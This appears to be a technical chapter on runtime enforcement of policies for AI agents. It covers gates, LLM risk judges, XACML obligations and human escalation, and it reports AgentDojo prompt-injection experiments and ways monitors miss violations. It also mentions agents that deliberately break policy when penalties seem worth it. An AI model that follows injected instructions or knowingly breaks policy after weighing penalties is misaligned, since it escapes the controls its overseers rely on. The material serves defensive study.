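Schneider's example of the waiting user suggests that enforceability depends on who controls the action that causes the violation. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues added this idea to the theory by dividing actions into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. The monitor can only observe a clock tick. In most systems, the same is true of administrative changes, such as giving an employee a new role.

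They compare two rules with the same time limit. One forbids logins for at least 3 time units after a failure. The other requires a delivery within 3 time units of a request. Both are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule, because it can refuse a login. A missing delivery becomes a violation when the clock ticks past the limit, and the monitor can't stop the clock. The finance office's one-hour limit on confirmations has the same form as the delivery rule.

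Basin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be enforceable. The empty trace must comply. Every violating trace must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant, and that does not end in an action the monitor can only observe. There must also be an algorithm that decides whether a finite trace can still be extended to a compliant one.

Rules that sound almost the same can differ in whether they meet these conditions. Suppose a manager withdraws approval of supplier A. The policy layer can enforce "No payment to A after the withdrawal" because it can block the payment that would violate the rule. It can't enforce "No payment to A may be in progress at the moment of withdrawal", because the withdrawal itself could violate the rule and the policy layer doesn't control the manager.

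Khoury and Hallé refine the division, because a monitor may be able to block an action but not insert it, or the reverse. For example, a monitor can stop an e-mail that the program tries to send, but may not be able to write one on its behalf. It can add a delay, but it can't remove one that has already occurred.

External data is a common source of such limits. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, point out that a program determines the content of its outputs, while its environment determines the content of its inputs. A monitor can correct an outgoing message fairly easily. It can also close the channel for an incoming message, supply a default value or change the content before the program reads it, but it can't control what the sender writes. A policy layer can therefore enforce "the agent makes no payment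 to unverified bank details", but not "suppliers send us only genuine bank details".

### Ray's theorem for agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray's gate can allow, block or replace each proposed action. The decision may depend on the actions already carried out, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a supplier is on the approved list. For this theorem, Ray assumes the answers are always correct.

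The gate has to meet two requirements, soundness and transparency. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes them as the usual minimum for an enforcer. Soundness means the actions carried out never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. Transparency means the gate does not interfere with an agent that follows the rule. In Ray's version, if everything the agent proposes complies with the rule, the gate must let every action through unchanged and immediately. A gate could trivially meet the first requirement alone by blocking every action, or the second alone by allowing every action.

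Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory can distinguish finite traces that have broken the rule from those that haven't. The memory in Ray's model consists of a fixed number of internal states, a fixed number of stored values and a set of counters. It can keep a separate counter for each supplier or each day, however many there are. The budget rule is a safety property, but a gate without counters can't enforce it because it can't distinguish the traces that have broken the rule from those that haven't.

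One half of the proof constructs a gate that, if its memory can record enough to detect a violation, tracks the trace and refuses exactly those actions that would complete one. The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, it forbids some infinite trace whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of a compliant trace. At each step, the trace up to and including the proposed action could still continue into a compliant one, so transparency requires the gate to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden trace, which violates soundness.

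The confirmation rule is Ray's own example. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow it, because the agent may be about to send the confirmation and blocking the payment would then interfere with a compliant trace. But the agent may instead do other things forever and never confirm, and nobody can take back the payment the gate allowed. An edit automaton avoids this problem by delaying the payment, which the gate can't do because it has to decide immediately.

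Ray shows that letting the gate replace actions doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules, although a good replacement may inconvenience the user less than a refusal. Letting it choose at random doesn't enlarge the set either. The theorem covers escalation to a human only if the human always returns a compliant action, and Ray makes no claim about people who sometimes make mistakes. The theorem also does not account for side effects of a refusal, such as delay or repeated attempts, and it assumes that the gate has the whole relevant trace, which a gate attached to one of several agents may lack.

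A company can still get much of what it wants by choosing a similar rule that is a safety property. As with Schneider's seller, the gate could block everything except a confirmation while a payment is unconfirmed. The agent might still stop without confirming, but it could never have more than one unconfirmed payment. This enforcement would be less transparent with respect to the original rule, because the gate would also block a harmless lookup between the payment and its confirmation.

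### Checking rules before anyone installs them

Basin and colleagues show that a program can determine whether a gate can enforce a rule, provided that a machine with a fixed number of states can check the rule. The program's memory use grows moderately with the length of the rule, though its running time may grow much faster. Such a program also exists for rules with time limits in a standard temporal logic, but it needs considerably more computing resources. No program can decide enforceability for every rule that needs a stack, which is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. One such rule, which requires a system to undo its steps in reverse order after a failure, is still enforceable if the monitor can prevent every action.

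Ray asks the more basic question of whether a set of rules forbids anything at all. A contract that can never block an action is probably a mistake, and a good contract editor should warn about it. But no program can give this warning reliably if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so the question becomes equivalent to asking whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The gate can still enforce such rules one action at a time.

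The question becomes answerable again under three restrictions that many business rules already meet. Counters can only go up, the gate can compare each counter only with a fixed number, and counters for different suppliers must not affect each other. The analysis is then finite for two reasons. Once a counter passes the largest number in the rules, its exact value no longer matters. And if a cap applies to each supplier separately, any possible violation can be produced by payments to one supplier alone, so the analysis needs to follow only one supplier.

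Spending caps, rate limits and "no messages after the user withdraws access" all fit these restrictions. A daily budget also fits if a trusted clock supplies the date, because each day can have its own counter and none has to be reset. A budget that refunds can replenish does not fit, because its counter would have to go down. It may still be possible to analyse such a budget, but Ray's method does not cover it.

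### Rules that need a judgement about meaning

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate's checks return correct answers. This is reasonable for checking whether the team has spent 10 credits today, but not for checking whether an e-mail contains personal data. For example, a message saying that the buyer in the Leeds office is off sick again contains personal data, but no name or number. The rule against sending such a message to outsiders is a safety property, since the violation happens at the moment of sending, but the violation is hard to recognise.

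One alternative is a stricter rule that code can check exactly. In Schneider's first worked example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The company could likewise forbid its agent to write to outsiders once it has opened a personnel record. Checking this rule doesn't require understanding the text, but the rule also blocks every harmless message to outsiders after that point. As Schneider warns, it works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the agent can send something.

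The alternative is a fallible judge, usually a language model, that gives each action a risk score. The gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. The gate's miss rate is the share of violating actions it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that this trade-off has a limit. For any given miss rate, the lowest possible false-block rate depends only on the information the judge receives. Combining the judge's scores differently or adding more software around them cannot lower that rate, but giving the judge more useful information can.

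One of Ray's experiments shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the information it receives. The experiment used 123 pairs of identical tool calls with identical instructions, which came from the user in one call and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that received only the call could do no better than chance. When also told the source, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

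### What small error rates add up to

Suppose that the company's agents propose 10,000 actions and that 10 of them violate the rule. The gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 2%. The expected numbers are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{violations stopped} &= 0.90 \times 10 = 9,\\
\text{compliant actions blocked} &= 0.02 \times 9{,}990 \approx 200.
\end{aligned}$$

The gate stops nine of the ten violations, but only about 4% of its blocks are justified, so an employee who reviews the blocked actions will find about 22 false alarms for every real violation. The ratio is this high mostly because violations are rare, and even a much better judge would produce mostly false alarms here. Halving the false-block rate, for example, would still leave about 11 false alarms for each real violation.

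Long tasks make false blocks more noticeable. If a task has 50 compliant steps and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

To bring this down to 5%, the company would need a false-block rate of about 0.1% per step. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misreads one message about a supplier may misread the next one too. False blocks would then affect fewer tasks, with more blocks in each affected task.

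### What calibration guarantees

A company can choose the threshold by testing the judge on known violations. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control. Suppose that the company has $n$ examples of violations, expects tasks of $H$ steps and will tolerate a probability $\delta$ that a task contains a missed violation. It sorts the examples by risk score and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

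$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor .$$

With 39 examples, single-step tasks and a tolerance of 10%, $k$ is 4. The gate then blocks everything that scores at least as high as the fourth-lowest example. If $k$ is 0, the company has too few examples to support the guarantee, and the gate must block everything.

The number of example violations needed grows quickly with the length of the task. A tolerance of 5% requires at least 19 for single-step tasks and at least 999 for 50-step tasks. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single actions avoids this growth, but the company then needs examples of complete tasks that resemble its real ones.

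The guarantee is an average over many tasks and many possible sets of examples, so it provides little information about any particular message. It also relies on future violations resembling the examples, and it doesn't limit false blocks. Ray also finds that someone who can manipulate the text that the judge reads can raise its miss rate, so a guarantee based on ordinary examples doesn't apply to attacks.

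### The test of 23 judges

Ray tested 23 judges on instructions for 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The probability that a judge scored a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant item ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

The calibrated gates blocked many compliant items. With a tolerance of 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, because the half of the data that Ray used for calibration contained too few violations. With a tolerance of 10%, the reference judge, Google's Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant items. With a tolerance of 20%, it missed about 14% of violations, but given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

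These results probably make judges look worse than they would in deployment. The items were short instructions without context, and Ray labelled them by their source, not by whether they looked dangerous. Judges from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with these labels. On a separate set of 60 tool calls Ray assembled, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to the same 10% tolerance missed about 6% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. The gap between 3% and 78% suggests that a company learns little from a judge's average score on someone else's benchmark.

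### What happens after a block

A deeper limitation of tests on a fixed list of actions is that a blocked agent usually tries something else. Ray illustrates this with two imaginary agents that behave identically until they are blocked. After a block, one finishes harmlessly and the other may propose a new violation. A gate that allows no violations has to keep blocking the second agent but can leave the first alone. Recordings made without a gate would look the same for both agents, so analyzing them could not reveal this difference.

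A gate that remembers earlier blocks can therefore block fewer compliant proposals for the same limit on risk. In a small mathematical model, Ray let a blocked agent make one more proposal. This second proposal received the same risk score whatever the first had scored, but it was a violation with probability 60% if the first had scored high and 2% if the first had scored low. With a 5% limit on the risk of a missed violation, a gate that remembered the first score blocked 0.55 compliant proposals per task on average. The best gate without that memory blocked 0.86, and the best with a single fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

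Ray then ran real agents with a gate in place. A 7-billion-parameter agent worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes, each with an attempted prompt injection, under three conditions:

| Condition | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | 0% |
| Gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |
| Gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |

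The smaller judge's gate prevented most attacks, but it blocked 78% of calls. In the 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so blocking 85% of calls only reduced task completion, from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge's gate was far less disruptive, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the benchmark. The experiment did not include a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random, so it's unclear how much of the smaller judge's protection came from recognising attacks.

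Ray repeated 389 episodes with and without a gate to compare individual outcomes. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the differences may come from ordinary variation between runs, since the agent without a gate fell for 45 attacks in these episodes the first time and 38 the second.

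The static test also predicted poorly how a gate would perform. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried with live agents. In the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

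## Obligations attached to a permission

A gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule, even with a judge that never makes a mistake, because the agent breaks the rule by failing to act. Policies usually express such a rule as an obligation, which is a duty that a decision attaches to a permitted action and that somebody must carry out before, with or after that action. In this case, the agent may pay the supplier, but somebody must then confirm the payment to the finance office.

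### Provisions, obligations, advice and prohibitions

Bettini, Jajodia, Wang and colleagues (2002), in *Provisions and Obligations in Policy Management and Security Applications*, argued that many policies need more than a yes-or-no decision. They defined a provision as a condition that must hold, or an action that somebody must perform, before the decision, and an obligation as a condition or action that the users or the system must fulfil after it. An obligation can still be fulfilled before the permitted action. If the decision on a payment is "allow, and write a log entry", the enforcement point can write the entry before releasing the payment, and the entry is still an obligation because the decision created it.

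The purchasing company could have rules of all the following kinds:

| Kind of rule | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | A manager must approve a new supplier before the agent pays it | The payment does not go ahead |
| Obligation | The finance office must receive a confirmation within an hour of a payment | The payment stands, and somebody is in default |
| Advice | The decision comes with a suggestion to combine small orders | Nothing follows |
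| Prohibition | The agent may not pay a supplier on the fraud list | The rule holds |

Hilty, Basin and Pretschner (2005), in *On Obligations*, drew the line between provisions and obligations by the form of the logical formula. Provisions refer to the past or present, and obligations refer to the future:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{provision:}\quad & G(\text{payNew} \to \text{Once approved})\\
\text{obligation:}\quad & G(\text{pay} \to F_{\le 60}\,\text{confirm})
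\end{aligned}$$

Here "Once" means at some earlier time, and $F_{\le 60}$ means within the next 60 minutes. When the agent asks to pay, the decision point can check whether an approval exists but not whether a confirmation will follow. Hilty and colleagues studied usage control, which concerns what people do with data after receiving it. One of their examples is a duty not to pass the data on, which resembles a prohibition but binds only those who have accepted the data.

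A policy may also offer more than one route to the same permission. Suppose the agent may pay a new supplier either after a manager approves, or without approval if an employee audits the supplier within a week. Bettini and colleagues gave provisions and obligations numerical weights so that the system can select the least burdensome set. With a weight of 5 for the approval and 3 for the audit, it would select the audit. The weights should reflect that the approval has already happened when the agent pays, while the audit is only promised. A low weight for the audit makes sense only if employees reliably do their audits.

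### What XACML requires of the enforcement point

In XACML 3.0, a policy author can attach obligations to a rule or a policy, and the decision point returns them with its decision. When the decision is to permit, OASIS allows the enforcement point to grant access only if "it understands and it can and will discharge those obligations". If the permit for a payment carries an obligation called `confirm-to-finance`, an enforcement point that has no code for that obligation must therefore refuse the payment. The decision point can return advice in the same way, but the enforcement point may ignore it.

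This rule applies to two of the three types of enforcement point in the standard, called base and deny-biased. The third is permit-biased, and it grants access in every case except a refusal whose obligations it can discharge. A 2009 comment on the OASIS mailing list tabulated what each type does when it cannot discharge an obligation:

| Type of enforcement point | Decision was to permit | Decision was to deny |
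|---|---|---|
| Base | denies | permits |
| Deny-biased | denies | denies |
| Permit-biased | permits | permits |

The right-hand column is surprising. Suppose the policy refuses payments to suppliers on the fraud list and obliges the enforcement point to alert the fraud team. If the alert service is down, a permit-biased enforcement point would make the payment. A base one would too, on the comment's reading, although the standard requires only that it deny the payment if it can discharge the obligation and doesn't specify what it should do if it can't. A deny-biased enforcement point is the only safe choice for payments.

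The standard does not define specific obligations. The policy's author and the enforcement point's developer have to agree on what `confirm-to-finance` means, including whether queuing an e-mail is enough. The decision point also gets no report on what happens after its decision. A 2012 reply on the OASIS mailing list pointed out that the decision remains a permit even if the enforcement point then refuses access, and that the decision point cannot detect this. A log of decisions alone would therefore list payments that never took place, and it could not show whether anyone confirmed the ones that did.

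An obligation can also get lost before it reaches the enforcement point. The decision point returns a rule's obligations only if it evaluated the rule and the rule's result matches the final decision. Suppose one rule permits payments to known suppliers, and another permits payments below 5 credits with a duty to confirm. A payment of 1 credit to a known supplier satisfies both. Under the permit-overrides combining method, the decision point may stop as soon as one rule permits the payment. If it evaluates the known-supplier rule first and stops there, it doesn't return the duty to confirm. OASIS recommends combining methods with a fixed order where such variation is unacceptable. That makes the result repeatable, but a badly chosen order would lose the duty every time. Attaching the duty to the policy that contains both rules is safer, because the duty then applies whichever rule permits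 the payment.

### What the 2026 draft changes

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) is a draft successor to XACML 3.0 that no longer depends on XML. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), published the same day in February, is the XML version of the ACAL model.

The draft keeps the central rule word for word, so an enforcement point that isn't permit-biased must still refuse access if it can't discharge an obligation that came with a permit. The draft still defines no standard obligations. It does change the syntax by merging obligations and advice, which had separate elements in version 3.0, into a single type called a notice. The `IsObligation` property, which defaults to false, distinguishes the two.

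If an author writes a notice to confirm payments but forgets to set this property, the notice is therefore only advice. The policy is still valid, the enforcement point may ignore the notice, and no error message appears. A company that moves to the new format should have its policy editor require an explicit value for this property in every notice.

The draft also lets each notice have its own condition. The company could write one rule that permits all payments to known suppliers but attaches the duty to confirm only to payments above 2 credits. This is a simple way to make exceptions, provided the decision point has the relevant facts when it decides.

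### The life of an obligation

A duty that lasts beyond the decision needs a record of its own. Such a record should contain at least

$$o = (b,\ a,\ r,\ [t_0, t_1],\ e),$$

where $b$ is the bearer, who owes the duty, $a$ is the action due, $r$ is the party to whom the bearer owes it, $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the earliest and latest permitted times, and $e$ is the evidence that will count as performance. The record then passes through some of these states:

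| State | What brings it about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The decision point attaches the duty to a decision | The decision on payment 17 requires a confirmation within an hour |
| Accepted | The bearer commits to the duty | The enforcement point has the code and the access to send it |
| Pending | The payment takes effect and the time limit starts | The bank executes payment 17 at 14:00 |
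| Discharged | Valid evidence arrives in time | The finance office returns a receipt for payment 17 |
| Waived | Somebody with authority releases the bearer | The head of finance exempts payment 17 |
| Overdue | The deadline passes without evidence or a waiver | It is after 15:00 and no receipt has arrived |

Several of these steps are easy to get wrong. If the bank rejects the payment, there is nothing to confirm, so the duty should lapse instead of becoming pending. The evidence has to identify the payment, because otherwise one message could discharge the duties for two payments, as it did in the temporal formula for ContrAgent. A confirmation that arrives at 15:20 may end the duty, but the record should still show that it was late. Waivers need rules about who may grant them, because an agent that could waive its own duties would not be bound by them.

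A bearer that accepts a duty may still be unable to perform it. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006) studied this problem in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*. They call a system state accountable if a duty can go unmet only through its bearer's negligence. In a state that is not accountable, even a diligent bearer may lack the permission it needs when the duty falls due.

The purchasing agents could easily get into such a state. Suppose the company forbids an agent to send any message after it has opened a personnel record. An agent pays a supplier at 14:00 and opens a personnel record at 14:10. The payment obliges it to send a confirmation, which the company's rule now forbids. Each rule makes sense on its own, and a check of the payment alone would find no problem. A policy layer that tracks pending duties could refuse access to the record until the agent has sent the confirmation.

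Limited capacity can cause the same problem. If the agents make 40 payments at 14:00 and the finance office's system accepts 30 messages an hour, at least ten confirmations will be late. The decision point can predict this only if it counts pending obligations before permitting another payment.

### Who owes the duty

How strongly a system can guarantee that a duty is performed depends heavily on who bears it. If the enforcement point does, trusted code performs the duty. When the duty can come before the action, as writing a log entry can, the enforcement point can withhold the payment until the entry exists. A duty that must come afterwards depends on the enforcement point continuing to work and being able to reach the finance office, so an outage can still leave it unperformed.

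If the agent must fulfill the obligation itself, the system can guarantee only that it will issue the obligation and detect a failure to fulfill it. The agent's acceptance is weak evidence that it will comply, because a language model that writes "I will confirm this payment" may still not make the confirmation call. Its context may have grown long, an injected instruction may have diverted it, or the task may have ended. The policy layer can remind the agent and restrict what it does next.

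A policy layer may have no way to make a third party meet an obligation. Suppose a supplier receives the company's bank details and must delete them after 30 days. The company's policy layer can't perform the deletion and probably can't observe it. Hilty and colleagues distinguished duties that the other side can observe being performed from duties that it can't. When nobody can directly observe whether a duty was performed, the company must rely on indirect evidence, such as an audit or a signed statement, and a signed statement shows only what the supplier claims. Human review is also a duty for someone outside the software, but the agent can wait for the result before acting.

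### Why a deadline does not help a gate that can only block

The one-hour limit makes the confirmation rule a safety property, but a gate still can't enforce it, because the passing of time completes the violation and a gate can only refuse actions. The same is true of the delivery rule that Basin and colleagues studied. After the gate allows the payment at 14:00, it can refuse other actions during the next hour, such as looking up a delivery date, but refusing them doesn't produce a confirmation. The deadline only lets the system detect the violation at a definite time, 15:00.

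An enforcer can do better if it can also perform the missing action. *In the Nick of Time* (Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, 2016) studies enforcers that prevent a violation by acting before a deadline expires. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet et al., 2024) extends this approach. Its tool, WhyEnf, enforces rules written in a temporal logic with time limits and variables for things such as people and records. It can suppress some events and cause others, and it can act without waiting for the program to do something. In a case study on rules derived from the EU's data protection law, it enforced all the policies in real time with modest overhead.

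Such an enforcer has to start early enough. If a message takes at most $\ell$ minutes to arrive, including any retries, and the time limit is $D$ minutes, the enforcer must act by

$$t_{\text{act}} = t_{\text{pay}} + D - \ell.$$

With a limit of 60 minutes and a maximum delay of 2 minutes, the enforcer must send the confirmation by 14:58. Waiting until then gives the agent the best chance to write its own message, with details the enforcer may not have. If the delay has no known maximum, no choice of $t_{\text{act}}$ guarantees that the message arrives in time.

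### Three remedies for the missing confirmation

The purchasing company could first try to turn the obligation into a provision, so that the agent has to notify the finance office before it pays. A gate can enforce this by refusing any payment without a matching notice. However, the bank's transaction number doesn't exist when the notice is sent, so the notice can't confirm the payment. Some announced payments will also fail, and the finance office would have to find out which. This remedy works if the office mainly wants to know what the agents intend to spend, but not if it wants to reconcile its accounts.

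Alternatively, the enforcement point could send the confirmation itself as soon as the bank replies. It has the amount, the supplier and the transaction number, which is probably all the finance office needs. The message then doesn't depend on the agent, which might forget to send it or be talked out of it. A crash between the payment and the message could still stop the confirmation from going out. If the enforcement point stores the pending duty before it calls the bank, it can find the duty after a restart and check with the bank whether the payment went through. This approach would not suit a duty that requires judgement, such as explaining why the agent chose this supplier, because the enforcement point doesn't have that information.

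The remaining option is to leave the duty with the agent, detect when the agent fails to perform it, and impose a consequence. When a confirmation is overdue, the system could alert a manager and block the agent's further payments. However, the agents could spend a new day's entire budget of 10 credits, in ten payments of 1 credit, before the first confirmation became overdue. A limit on pending duties takes effect sooner. If the gate refuses any payment while two confirmations are outstanding, there are never more than two unconfirmed payments, but a third payment has to wait even if the first two confirmations are not yet late.

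Unlike a person, a program has no reason to avoid a fine unless its developers built it to take fines into account, and even then it may decide that the fine is worth paying. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a policy language, AOPL-P, in which agents weigh penalties against their goals and may deliberately choose a plan that breaks a policy when the stakes are high. A consequence that stops the agent from making more payments does not depend on how the agent weighs penalties.

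For routine confirmations, it seems best to have the enforcement point send the message, with a separate timer as a backup that alerts the finance office if no receipt arrives. The timer is separate because an enforcement point that has crashed can't report that it failed to send the message.

### AgenticRei

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, around four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, their term for waivers. The prototype uses Rei, an older policy language, and covers both tool calls and messages between agents. The enforcement point represents each tool call or message as a subject, an action and a resource. The logic engine RDFox then returns a permit with any attached obligations, a prohibition, or a default denial. An internal error or a timeout also leads to a denial.

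In the main example of an obligation, an agent may install software on a company computer but must notify the chief information security officer. The rule that permits the installation links to this duty. Rei calls the link a "provision", although the duty is an obligation in Bettini and colleagues' terms. When the agent asks to install something, the system allows it, registers the duty with a deadline and adds the text of the duty to the tool's result. If the agent doesn't meet the deadline, the system triggers an escalation.

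Joshi and colleagues say the installation is permitted only if the agent accepts the duty, but their procedure has no step for acceptance. The agent receives the text of the duty with the result of the installation, when it is too late to refuse. The system reliably issues the duty but only monitors whether the agent discharges it, so this is a case of detecting a default and imposing a consequence. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the difference between issuing a duty and discharging it.

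A second example shows how a waiver works. An agent may make high-value payments only with a credential from the treasury, and it must then file a currency transaction report with the US authorities for each payment. A dispensation waives this duty if the other party belongs to a class that the law exempts. The example also shows how hard such rules are to write precisely. The printed policy gives the 15-day time limit only in a comment, which the logic engine would not treat as a deadline. It also attaches the duty to every payment with treasury approval, although the accompanying text describes a duty for payments above a reporting threshold.

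AgenticRei resolves conflicts through named priorities between specific rules. For the treasury credential, one priority makes the permission override the prohibition, and another makes the dispensation override the duty to report. This makes it easier to see why a payment went through than under Cedar, where a `forbid` always wins, and an auditor can ask who approved a given priority. However, policy writers may have to look for conflicts among many pairs of rules. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, although most will never conflict. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei has no check for such conflicts before a policy goes into use.

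Rules can also refer to classes. If the company's class hierarchy lists treatment plans as a subclass of protected health information, a prohibition on reading protected health information also covers treatment plans. An obligation can extend to new types of transaction in the same way, without a change to the rule, as long as somebody classifies each new type correctly.

On a single machine, the prototype took less than 10 milliseconds in total to check for prohibitions and permissions and look up any obligations. The logic engine's query took less than one millisecond, and most of the time went on communication between the components. Joshi and colleagues call these measurements preliminary. They did not report how often real agents fulfilled their obligations, which matters more for this design than a few milliseconds of delay. The prototype also only simulates credential verification,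 by comparing the issuer's name with the trusted issuers named in the policy.

As a next step, they propose signed digital receipts. The security officer's system would issue a receipt for each notification, and AgenticRei would store it next to the duty. An auditor could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt. A receipt would be much better evidence than the agent's own statement that it had sent a message, but the recipient would have to run a system that issues receipts.

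### Do current engines lack obligations?

XACML 3.0 attaches obligations to decisions and specifies what an enforcement point must do if it can't discharge them, and the 2026 draft keeps both features. OASIS has also published a specification that uses obligations to support separation of duties, which means, for example, that nobody should both request and approve the same payment. Joshi and colleagues are therefore wrong about XACML when they claim in their abstract that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover only permissions and prohibitions. In their section on related work, they acknowledge that XACML has obligations and make the narrower objection that these are instructions to the enforcement point and that XACML does not manage them over time.

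Neither version of XACML has a standard way to record that a duty is pending, discharged or overdue. Cedar and Rego also lack one, since they have no built-in construct for duties. A Rego policy can list duties in its output, but the language does not require the enforcement point to carry them out. The Open Digital Rights Language, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, defines duties, but according to Joshi and colleagues it does not specify how to enforce or track them.

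Waivers are less novel than the paper suggests. If the exemption is known when the agent asks to pay, a condition on a notice in the 2026 draft has the same effect as AgenticRei's dispensation, because the decision point never creates the duty. But a waiver granted while the duty is pending requires a system that tracks duties.

XACML is stricter than AgenticRei in one respect. Its base and deny-biased enforcement points may grant access only if they can and will discharge the obligation, whereas AgenticRei lets the agent act first and then checks whether it complied. A company can combine the two by making the XACML obligation "register this duty, with its deadline, in the tracking system". The enforcement point can discharge that obligation before it releases the payment, and must refuse the payment if the tracking system does not respond. Every payment that goes through would then have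 a record of the duty to confirm it, although the confirmation could still be late.

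## Escalation to a human as an obligation

When a decision point escalates a payment, a manager is obliged to approve or reject it. The gate can hold the payment until then, but it can't make the manager answer. An escalation rule therefore has to specify what happens if nobody answers, and the company needs enough reviewers so that this rarely happens.

### Request and resolution

An escalation has two phases. In the request phase, the enforcement point suspends the action and asks somebody for a decision. In the resolution phase, an answer arrives or the deadline passes, and the policy layer allows or refuses the action. The request should fix everything on which the resolution depends:

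| What the request fixes | Purchasing example |
|---|---|
| The exact action and its arguments | Pay new supplier A 3 credits, to a given bank account, for invoice 82 |
| The accountable role | The purchasing manager, or a named deputy |
| The evidence for the reviewer | The invoice, the supplier's registration and the source of the bank details |
| The deadline | 16:00 today |
| The outcome if nobody answers | Refuse the payment |

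The policy layer should take the evidence from its own records rather than the agent's description, because an injected instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead the manager through that description. Many products show reviewers much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some approval prompts that give no context for the action and others that show only the raw command, which people without technical training usually can't judge.

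*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) gives an example based on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. If an agent proposes a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the enforcement point holds it for up to 600 seconds. A procurement manager can approve, refuse or modify the order during that time, and the system refuses it if nobody answers. The company chooses the threshold and the time limit, since the law specifies neither. A modified order goes through all the checks again, because changing the amount could accidentally break another rule.

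If the system allowed the order after 600 seconds without a response, escalation would be useless when reviewers are busiest. Refusing the order also causes a problem, because a timeout in Besanson's pseudocode ends the whole run, whereas an agent that receives a refusal makes a new plan. A manager who doesn't respond can therefore be more disruptive than one who says no.

### An approval covers one action

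If the system records only that an approval exists, the agent can use it to pay a different supplier, as in the earlier trace, pay a different amount, or pay twice. To prevent this, the enforcement point can store the proposed call, attach the approval to a digest of it (a short code that changes if any argument changes), and execute only the stored call, once. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this requirement to European payment rules, under which a payer's confirmation code is valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw. An approval should also expire, and later events may invalidate it sooner.

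The text of a command doesn't always determine its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Approval should therefore cover both the command and the contents of the file at the time of review.

In practice, many users give blanket approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had written a standing rule by June 2026 that allowed some shell commands. Most of these rules allowed any command or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Also, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

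Software that interprets consent can make a similar mistake. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the wrongly approved actions it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

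A company may reasonably want to allow a class of payments, such as payments of up to 2 credits to supplier A this week. It should write that permission as a policy rule with its own limits, rather than leave software to infer it from one approval.

### The Runtime Assurance Contract

A request can name a role and a deadline even if nobody in that role has time to answer. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, addresses this with the Runtime Assurance Contract, which treats the availability of reviewers as a condition for acting. The contract has six parts:

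$$C_{RA} = \langle \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{K}, \Pi, \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{G} \rangle$$

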